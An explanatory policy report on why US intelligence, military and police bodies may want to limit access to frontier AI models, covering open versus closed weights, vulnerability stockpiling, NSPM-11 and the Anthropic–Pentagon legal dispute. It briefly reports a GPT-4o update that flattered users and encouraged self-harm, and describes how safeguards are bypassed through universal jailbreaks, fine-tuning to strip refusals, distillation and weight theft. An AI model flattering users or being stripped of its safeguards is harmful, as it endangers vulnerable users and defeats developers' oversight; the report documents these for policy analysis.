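# Intelligence, law enforcement and military interests in restricting broad access to AI models

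## How access to AI models works and how it can be limited

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can write software, find security flaws in existing software, and sort through more text than a team of analysts could read. Intelligence services, armed forces and police want to use the most capable models, known as frontier models, and also have an interest in who else can use them. The United States began to act on that second interest in 2026. In June, an executive order invited developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking ability before release. Ten days later, an export directive barred foreigners from using two models made by the American company Anthropic. Both measures relied on the developers keeping their models on computers they control. A government has far fewer ways to limit access to a model that anyone can download.

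### Training and weights

A model of this kind is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections of varying strength between them. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In the first stage, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and a procedure slightly adjusts the connections whenever the network makes an error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, developers adapt the model to particular work and also train it to refuse harmful requests.

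A model's weights are the strengths of the connections in its network at the end of training, stored as billions of numbers in a set of files. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes the weights as compressed knowledge, whereas the program code sets out only the structure of the network. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can therefore use the model without the developer. The weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, though running a large model still requires expensive machines.

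In a finished product, the developer usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent to the model with each user's request, and filters that check requests or answers. Logs record what users asked. These parts are important for control, but they are separate from the weights, so a person who runs the weights on a private machine can leave them out.

### What a developer can still control

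The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access. At the most restrictive level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, people can use it through an app. At the third, other companies' software can send it requests through a programming interface (API). At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further for their own needs, while the weights stay with the developer. Models at these four levels are usually called closed. At the remaining three, anyone can download the weights, under a stricter or looser licence and with or without the training data and code. Examples include R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama 4. "Open-weight" is a more exact term for such models than "open source", which many people use, because most of their developers do not release the training data and code.

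With a closed model, every request passes through a service that the developer controls. The developer can ask customers who they are and refuse some of them, block a request, watch for misuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or switch the service off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous one. Later that year it released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone use it or retrieved the copies already downloaded.

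The developer of an open-weight model has almost no control over it after release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take down its copy, which stops many casual users, but determined users can find the files elsewhere. Users can also disable filters, and a modest amount of further training can undo the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that the Chinese developer Z.ai can guard the service it hosts but cannot control its weights on other people's hardware.

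Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer than other safeguards, because the model never learns the material and a user has to teach it from scratch. This has worked fairly well for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, though not in every attempt. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether it can work for hacking, because the knowledge attackers need is closely tied to the knowledge defenders need.

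Limits on closed models can also fail. Some prompts, known as universal jailbreaks, get a model past its safeguards on almost any subject. Far.ai, a non-profit research group, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and turned up hundreds of them. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is known as distillation. And thieves could steal the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but the report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The developer of a closed model can patch a jailbreak once somebody finds it, but if the weights were stolen, it would be in the same position as the developer of an open-weight model.

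### Flaws, exploits and partial access

A developer can also release a model but withhold some of its capabilities. So far the main candidate for withholding has been hacking. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a vulnerability that the company found using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. An attacker could remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it in a particular way, which is the exploit. Until Anthropic reported it, the flaw was also a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers did not know about it and so could not have fixed it. They have since patched it.

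Repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, about 50 at first. In June 2026 it extended the offer to roughly 150 more, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic instead offers its later models in separate public and vetted versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, with safeguards that block or weaken its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for vetted organisations. On one test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the vetted one 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference to ordinary researchers there. Anthropic gives only the vetted version's score for its hacking tests, so it is unclear how much the safeguards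 limit hacking, the area where their effect matters most.

### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects US government systems. It is part of the Defense Department, which runs the armed forces and buys their technology. The department is also called the Pentagon, after its headquarters, and, since 2025, the Department of War. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy across the government. The FBI investigates federal crimes and foreign spying inside the United States.

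The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's national standards institute, NIST, tests commercial AI models. It runs unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that by November 2026 the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its own vocabulary. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses the new name, though its earlier assessments still carry the name CAISI.

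In Britain, GCHQ intercepts communications, and its National Cyber Security Centre protects British networks. Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, supports national police forces with analysis and shared data but makes no arrests itself.

Several of these bodies both attack and defend computer systems. The NSA lists "combined defense and offense operations" among its cybersecurity services on its recruitment page, *Mission Is Just The Beginning*. GCHQ and the Pentagon also do both, and the FBI warns companies of intrusions and, with a court's permission, breaks into suspects' devices. When an agency with both jobs learns of a zero-day, it has to decide whether to have the maker fix the flaw or keep it for use against a target, which works only until the flaw is fixed. Such an agency can have reasons both to support and to oppose broad access to a model that finds flaws.

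### What, for whom, when and by what force

"Restricting access" covers measures with little in common. They differ in what they limit, for whom, at what point in a model's life, and what happens to a developer who declines. Many of the American examples come from Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and from *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI that covers the June export directive.

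| Question | Form | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Weights | Customers send requests to Claude 4 but never receive its weights | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| | Use of the service | Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | RUSI |
| | Certain functions | Safeguards in the public model Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| | Research findings | Details of software flaws, which Anthropic withheld until a fix was in place | Anthropic |
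| For whom? | The public | Mythos Preview, open only to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| | Foreigners | The June 2026 export directive | RUSI |
| | Unvetted users | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers of access | Anthropic |
| When? | Before release | Up to 30 days of government access under the executive order | Federal Register |
| | After release | OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o | Casper and colleagues |
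| By what force? | Request | The order's framework, which developers may decline to join | Federal Register |
| | Contract | Meta's licence for Llama, which restricts people who download the weights | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| | Law | The June 2026 export directive | RUSI |

A single measure can usually be described using all four questions. The export directive, for example, was a legal restriction on foreigners' use of a service, imposed after release. In practice its effect was broader than its wording, because Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying.

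Limits can also apply to research findings. For many of the flaws it had found, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details to attackers now. A pause in codebreaking research takes effect earlier, because it limits what researchers look for.

Some combinations in the table hardly exist, because no request or contract can bring back downloaded weights after release, and a law can at most punish people for using or sharing them. Requests and laws are also less distinct than the table suggests. The executive order rules out compulsory licensing of new models, but RUSI argues that the directive issued ten days later reminded developers that the government can order them to do what it has asked. This is an analyst's inference about the pressure on companies, and no agency has described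 the scheme that way. Law can also open models to scrutiny. The EU's AI Office has statutory powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, on published terms, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold that outsiders cannot check.

### Seeing a model, withholding it, knowing its users

Officials use the word "access" to mean several things. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling an audience near Washington, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One, this could mean using a company's service, running a version inside a government environment, or getting access in order to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires restricting anyone else's access.

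Under the executive order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before other early users get it. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow NIST to evaluate models before the public has them. An agency can use this early access to learn what a model does and prepare for it, but the release still goes ahead.

Keeping others from having a model works only as long as they can't find a substitute. It can also hurt the side that imposes the restriction. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the export dispute.

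A provider can pursue the third aim, knowing who uses a model, while serving a very large number of users. It can vet users to establish who they are and keep records of what they do. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for safety. Investigators could be interested in such records even where nobody wants to turn a customer away.

A single scheme can serve more than one of these aims. The executive order also provides for the government to help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early, so an agency that sees the model first also has a say in who else gets early access. All three aims are harder to achieve once an open-weight model is released, because everyone sees it at the same time, nobody can keep it from a rival, and there is no customer list. The White House has told developers that it will leave such models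 out of its testing scheme, according to Defense One.

How long a limit on access must last depends on its purpose. An agency that wants a first look at a model may need only a month. One that wants to deny a capability to a foreign government needs the limit to last as long as the capability could do damage, but it may only hold for a short time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

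## What intelligence agencies stand to gain from limited access

An intelligence service that finds a flaw in a foreign ministry's software can use it to read the ministry's files until somebody else finds the flaw and the maker repairs it. AI models that find flaws quickly could shorten that period, so an agency has a reason to want such models for itself and to want others to get them later. But the NSA and GCHQ also need flaws found and fixed, because their own countries' networks run much of the same software.

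### How a secret flaw becomes a source

An operation of this kind starts when a researcher, working for the agency or for a company that sells to it, finds a zero-day and writes an exploit for it. In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 exploits for such flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, though one exploit took 955. Operators use the exploit to get into the target's machine and then install an implant, a second program that stays there and does the spying.

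The access ends when an outsider finds the same flaw and reports it, the maker writes a patch, and the target installs it. Each step takes time. In a separate study of what cyber weapons cost to maintain, RAND found that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but only every 178 days for some industrial control systems, which run machinery. An agency might therefore lose access to a phone within weeks of a flaw becoming public but keep access to a factory for months. Ablon and Bogart use the term "immortal" for flaws in software that no one maintains anymore.

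Agencies do not need a secret flaw for every target, only for those that keep their software up to date. According to Ablon and Bogart, many offensive operations, and perhaps most, use flaws that are already public against organisations that have not installed the patches.

### Keep it or report it

When a US agency learns of a zero-day, it is supposed to put the flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for use. In Washington, "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a decision. The process was largely secret until November 2017, when the government published a charter setting out who takes part and what they must consider, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

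Under that charter, an agency that learns of a flaw notifies a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and the secretariat informs the other members. These include intelligence and law enforcement agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The members consider how many people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it is for spying or police work. They also consider how American companies and relations with allies would be affected if it came out that the government had known about the flaw. If they can't agree, a board of their representatives votes. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret. The process has an important gap, because an agency that obtained a flaw from a partner or supplier may have agreed not to disclose it.

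Officials regard disclosure as a loss. "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities," one of them said when the charter came out, according to FCW. But the NSA does not always argue for keeping a flaw secret. Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to report them to the maker.

Disclosing a flaw wastes the work that went into an exploit and may give away secrets about past operations. These losses are hard to weigh against the risk that somebody else finds the flaw and uses it against Americans. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cites two security specialists, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who argued that the process is "ill-equipped" to settle such questions. The article adds that if others rarely find the same flaws, a process run in good faith would seldom lead to the disclosure of anything the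 NSA holds. The decision depends heavily on this rate of rediscovery, which is also the number AI is most likely to change.

### How fast a stock of secrets shrinks

For a long time, people relied on anecdotes to argue about rediscovery. One of the best known is about Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which millions of websites used for encryption. According to *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), the flaw lay dormant for three years before two groups found it within a few days of each other.

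Ablon and Bogart estimated that after one year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of secret flaws. If outsiders find a share *r* of the remaining flaws every year, the fraction still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*) to the power *t*. The table applies this formula to RAND's 5.7% and to two higher rates chosen for illustration.

| Share found each year | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Half are gone in |
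|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 94% | 84% | 75% | about 12 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | about 3 years |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 1% | about 9 months |

An agency also finds new flaws to replace the ones it loses. If it adds *n* a year, its stock settles at roughly *n* divided by *r*. Ten new flaws a year support a stock of about 175 at the 5.7% rate but only about 17 at 60%. To get back to 175 at the 60% rate, the agency would have to find 105 a year. A good flaw-finding model raises *n* when the agency uses it and *r* when everyone else does. If only the agency has the model, *n* rises and *r* does not, which is the simplest argument that an intelligence service would benefit from limited access.

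Even if an agency kept a full stock of flaws, faster rediscovery would make long operations harder to plan. If half its flaws lasted less than nine months, it could still build exploits, since most take about a month or less, but it couldn't count on a particular flaw for an operation that takes years to prepare. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart already advised planners to rely on a specific zero-day mainly for short-term plans.

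The 5.7% figure is a shaky baseline, though. It counts only flaws that others disclosed, so it misses any that a foreign service found and kept secret. The NSA could still use such a flaw, but the foreign service could also use it against American networks. The overlap also depends on the period measured, ranging from under 1% over 90 days to 40% over the full 14 years. The same study estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which corresponds to losing about 13% a year in the formula above. One possible reason for the difference is that makers sometimes remove a flaw unknowingly when they rewrite the code around it.

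Logan Brown, the head of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-days, gave a much shorter estimate. He said that in his experience they lasted about a year on average and three years at most, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. An average of one year corresponds to losing about 63% of them annually. A seller has some interest in customers believing that zero-days expire quickly, but the flaws in RAND's data that came from outside suppliers also lasted only 1.4 years on average. So the 60% row in the table may describe part of the market before AI.

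RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. It attributed the wide range to uncertainty about how long the underlying flaws will last and how complex the weapons will be.

### Does AI find the flaws that agencies hold?

AI is already speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit them, and which types they find.

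Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox, while earlier testing with a Claude Opus model had found 22, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). The counts are only loosely comparable, because fourteen of the 22 were of high severity, whereas the severity of the 271 was not public. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reports that only three of the 271 warranted a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. An agency needs flaws that get it into a machine, so the figure of 271 probably overstates the threat to its stock of such flaws. Counting only the three CVEs may understate the threat, since Ablon and Bogart found that CVEs do not always give complete or accurate information about severity.

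An agency needs to know whether these are the same flaws it holds, but outsiders cannot check, because the agency's list is secret. RAND's explanation for the low overlap before AI suggests that the overlap will rise. Ablon and Bogart thought that people who build exploits for private use might look for different flaws from people who report them, and might use different methods. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks, often turns up different flaws from those a skilled person finds by hand. A language model can read code and reason about it, so defenders who use one work more like exploit builders. If the difference in methods was protecting secret flaws, those flaws have lost some of that protection. Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD also suggests that a flaw everyone has missed for decades is not safe from discovery.

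An agency's risk of losing a secret flaw depends heavily on how many flaws the software has. If a browser has 1,000 exploitable flaws and a model finds 271 of them at random, an agency holding one secret flaw has a 27% chance of losing it. With 10,000 flaws, the chance is under 3%. The real number is unknown, and models do not search at random. They presumably find the easier flaws first, and an agency's researchers may well have done the same.

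More people are also searching with tools of similar strength. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reported in his May newsletter that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher had already used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to find new flaws in real software. Two equally good models won't necessarily find the same flaws, but each additional search of the same code is another chance to find the one an agency is keeping. The rediscovery rate has therefore probably risen since 2017, though there isn't enough evidence to say whether it is now 10% or 60%.

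A flaw also stays open for a time after it is discovered. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes the latest models as able to find thousands of vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. Until a flaw is fixed, the agency can still use it, but so can anyone else who has found it.

### Keeping targets and rivals behind

The people an agency spies on can use AI to defend themselves. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that if technology companies use AI to continuously find and fix vulnerabilities in their own products, the supply of useful exploits could shrink, even if encryption does not improve. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports his argument and applies it to governments that buy commercial hacking tools for purposes such as getting into suspects' phones.

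Restricting access to a model might not protect the software flaws that an agency keeps secret for its own use. Firefox's makers need only one good report to fix a flaw for every user, including those in Moscow and Beijing. If fifty vetted American organisations have the model and foreigners have none, any of the fifty could still find and report the agency's secret flaws in widely used software. To protect those flaws, the agency would have to keep the model from defenders too. A restriction that let the fifty keep the model would help more with flaws in software that a target wrote for itself, or in how it set up its network, because the target would have to find those flaws itself and would want the model to do so.

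An agency also benefits when rivals find hacking difficult. Karpf writes in *The Monks and the Machine* that only a few hundred elite researchers and a handful of classified government programmes used to know how to attack software. This is a commentator's impression, but if it is roughly right, the scarcity of experts helped countries that could afford to employ them. The Cloud Security Alliance expects that ordinary criminals will soon have, if they don't already, abilities that once required the resources of a state.

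How much limits on the best models would help depends on the attacker. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents, and the devices had no second login check. The attack didn't involve a secret flaw, so a ban on the strongest flaw-finding model would not have prevented it. Cheaper models are also improving, and *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly worry about them as well as frontier models. Limits on the best models are more likely to help against a capable foreign service looking for flaws in well-defended software, and only until that service has such a model of its own.

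Rivals could use AI for analysis too. An agency that intercepts communications collects far more than its staff can read. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*, reported that the NSA's cybersecurity chief said AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. A foreign service with its own store of stolen American data would presumably gain in the same way. A developer can add safeguards against writing exploits, but it would be very hard to prevent this kind of analysis by withholding particular functions, because millions of ordinary customers use these models to sort and summarise documents.

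### Protecting the laboratories

Agencies speak more openly about keeping foreign spies out of AI companies. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said it was working with the companies against foreign intelligence services "actively targeting" their technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). A service that stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's controls. If the service also learned how the developer trained the model, it might be able to build the next one sooner.

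This interest is compatible with wide access. A company can secure its model weights and vet its staff while selling anyone access to the model. Tight security may even make wide access easier for an agency to accept. The NSA described its help as a way for the companies to develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

The NSA issued the statement after reports that AI companies had paused some codebreaking research under pressure from the agency. The NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", but DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that it did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow that research. The statement is therefore good evidence that the NSA wants to protect the companies, but what else it wants from them is less clear, because the statement is only weak evidence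 about that.

### The NSA as a user

The NSA is also a customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that it wanted access to all the models and that "we're going to take advantage of that". He said the agency had used AI in various forms for decades, and that the difference now was what the new models could do. He did not say which models the agency was using.

Current and former officials told *The New York Times*, according to Defense One, that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is the closest the public evidence comes to showing a frontier model being used for both the defensive and offensive sides of the agency's mission. But it describes an evaluation and does not establish that the NSA has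 used the model to break into anything.

A national security directive from June 2026 told intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and encouraged them to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Kosiba said that people would still have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

A model can help the NSA read intercepted documents faster even if everyone else gets it on the same day. A head start helps more with finding software flaws, because the agency can search for them before the software's makers and the agency's targets do. A month would be enough to find flaws and, at the median speed in RAND's data, to build exploits for some of them. But the agency could equally well use the month to warn the makers.

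### The same agency as defender

Americans use the same browsers, phones and operating systems as the people the NSA spies on. When the agency keeps a flaw in one of them secret, it leaves American users exposed to anyone else who finds it. If foreign services are also using AI to search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find the one the NSA kept, and the agency's defensive side has a stronger case for reporting flaws and letting more people look for them.

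Ablon and Bogart set out two arguments for keeping flaws secret, and AI weakens both. The first is that if flaws are very hard to find, others probably won't find the one an agency is keeping, but this becomes less convincing as finding flaws gets easier. The second is that if flaws are plentiful, reporting one protects users only slightly, since an attacker can use another. This assumes that people find and fix flaws a few at a time, and a software maker that can fix hundreds in one campaign may remove a large share of them. Ablon and Bogart also describe the opposing view that if there is any chance of an adversary finding a flaw, the possible harm is severe enough to justify reporting it at once. That argument becomes stronger as rediscovery speeds up. Healey and Daniel likewise argue that the United States must change how it decides which vulnerabilities to keep, because AI will soon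 find so many.

Wide access helps defenders most with software that no expert has examined. According to Karpf, the vast majority of software in use has never been audited, because the few people who could do it were expensive and had no financial reason to look at anything less prominent than Chrome or Apple's iOS. Access limited to selected partners can cover the largest products, but is unlikely to reach the small company that wrote the control software for a town's waterworks. With broad access, that company or a volunteer could check the code. GAO notes that defenders can use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code and to analyze large amounts of network data quickly.

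Allies have a similar problem. The commentary on British cyber defence published by Wired-Gov acknowledges that criminals and hostile states may misuse these tools, but it also raises the question of how Britain can avoid depending on others for them. An allied agency cannot use a model to defend its networks if the US government or an American company has cut off its access. American forces and companies rely on allied networks too.

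There is also a defensive argument for releasing a model slowly. When a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, giving it to everyone at once helps attackers find flaws that are still open, which is why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview at first. An agency's defenders may therefore want the same delay as its offensive teams, but to allow time for patching. Once software makers have fixed the flaws, the defenders' reason for a delay is mostly gone, while a unit that collects intelligence would be happy for it to continue.

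Repair is the bottleneck, so the US government set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI finds. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises for the programme overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. In October 2026, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center also joined other agencies in publishing guidance on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents, according to a press release by the NSA (2026).

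### How much is on the record

It is well documented that the US government keeps some software flaws secret and considers it a sacrifice to give them up, and AI clearly makes flaws easier to find. It is an inference that intelligence agencies therefore want to restrict access to AI models to protect their stock of secret flaws. None of the officials quoted here gave that reason, but their silence doesn't settle much either way, because an agency would be unlikely to admit that it wanted software to stay breakable.

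The government's actions are mixed evidence on whether it wants to protect secret flaws. Gold Eagle and the testing scheme that gives selected companies early access to new models both help makers find and fix flaws, so they would be odd choices if protecting secret flaws were the overriding aim. But the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models count as dangerously capable at hacking, and an agency with that role could learn what a model is able to find before the makers do. The NSA could use that knowledge to preserve a flaw, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

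How agencies handle the flaws that models find during government testing would be better evidence. If they promptly report those flaws to the affected vendors, early access is mainly serving defence. If they ask a developer to hold back a report, or keep many of the flaws secret after putting them through the equities process, the case for a secrecy motive would be much stronger. Most of the records that would show this are classified.

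## What armed forces want from AI developers

Armed forces deal with AI developers mainly as customers. They want to get the best models early, to have a supply that nobody can cut off or tie to conditions they dislike, and for opposing forces to have worse models. Only the third aim requires restricting other people's access. An army can get a new model on the day of its public release or a month before, and it can secure its supply with contracts, several suppliers and copies on its own machines. Armed forces want to deny models to foreign militaries, not to students or small businesses, but doing so affects the public because a foreign officer can download any model the public can.

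American officials have mostly asked for early access and a secure supply. In May 2026, while the White House was considering what became Executive Order 14409, some officials wanted the government to get new models first without blocking their release, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. For everyday use, the government can get a model after the public does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, and federal customers got it through a government-approved service in August, Defense One reported.

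### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Its text, published as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), covers access, suppliers and security.

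Besides telling these agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, Trump gave them 120 days, until early October, to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors. The stated purpose was "closing the capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The White House evidently thought that the public was ahead. It sought to close the gap by speeding up the agencies, and the published text contains no order to slow public access. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so the published text may not be the whole policy.

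Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Agencies are to buy from large and small companies, adapt commercial or open-source technology, and develop their own where commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs. They must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against these policies, agencies are to end its contracts as far as the law allows, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

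The memorandum's section on security comes closest to denying access to models, though its measures are meant to stop theft and copying rather than to restrict legitimate customers. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies. The agencies can share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and strengthen the physical and digital defences of data centres. The memorandum specifically mentions distillation.

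### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rule that no company may be able to withhold a system came just over three months after the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how much say a supplier should have. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

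In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

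Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

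Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

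Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures later that month. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war.

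Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin vacated the designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explained in a legal commentary.

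Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply-chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the judges split two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, and that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. The military and its contractors therefore remained barred from using Claude, despite the ruling in California.

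On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of former US officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

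The Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic's Claude without waiting for the courts. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

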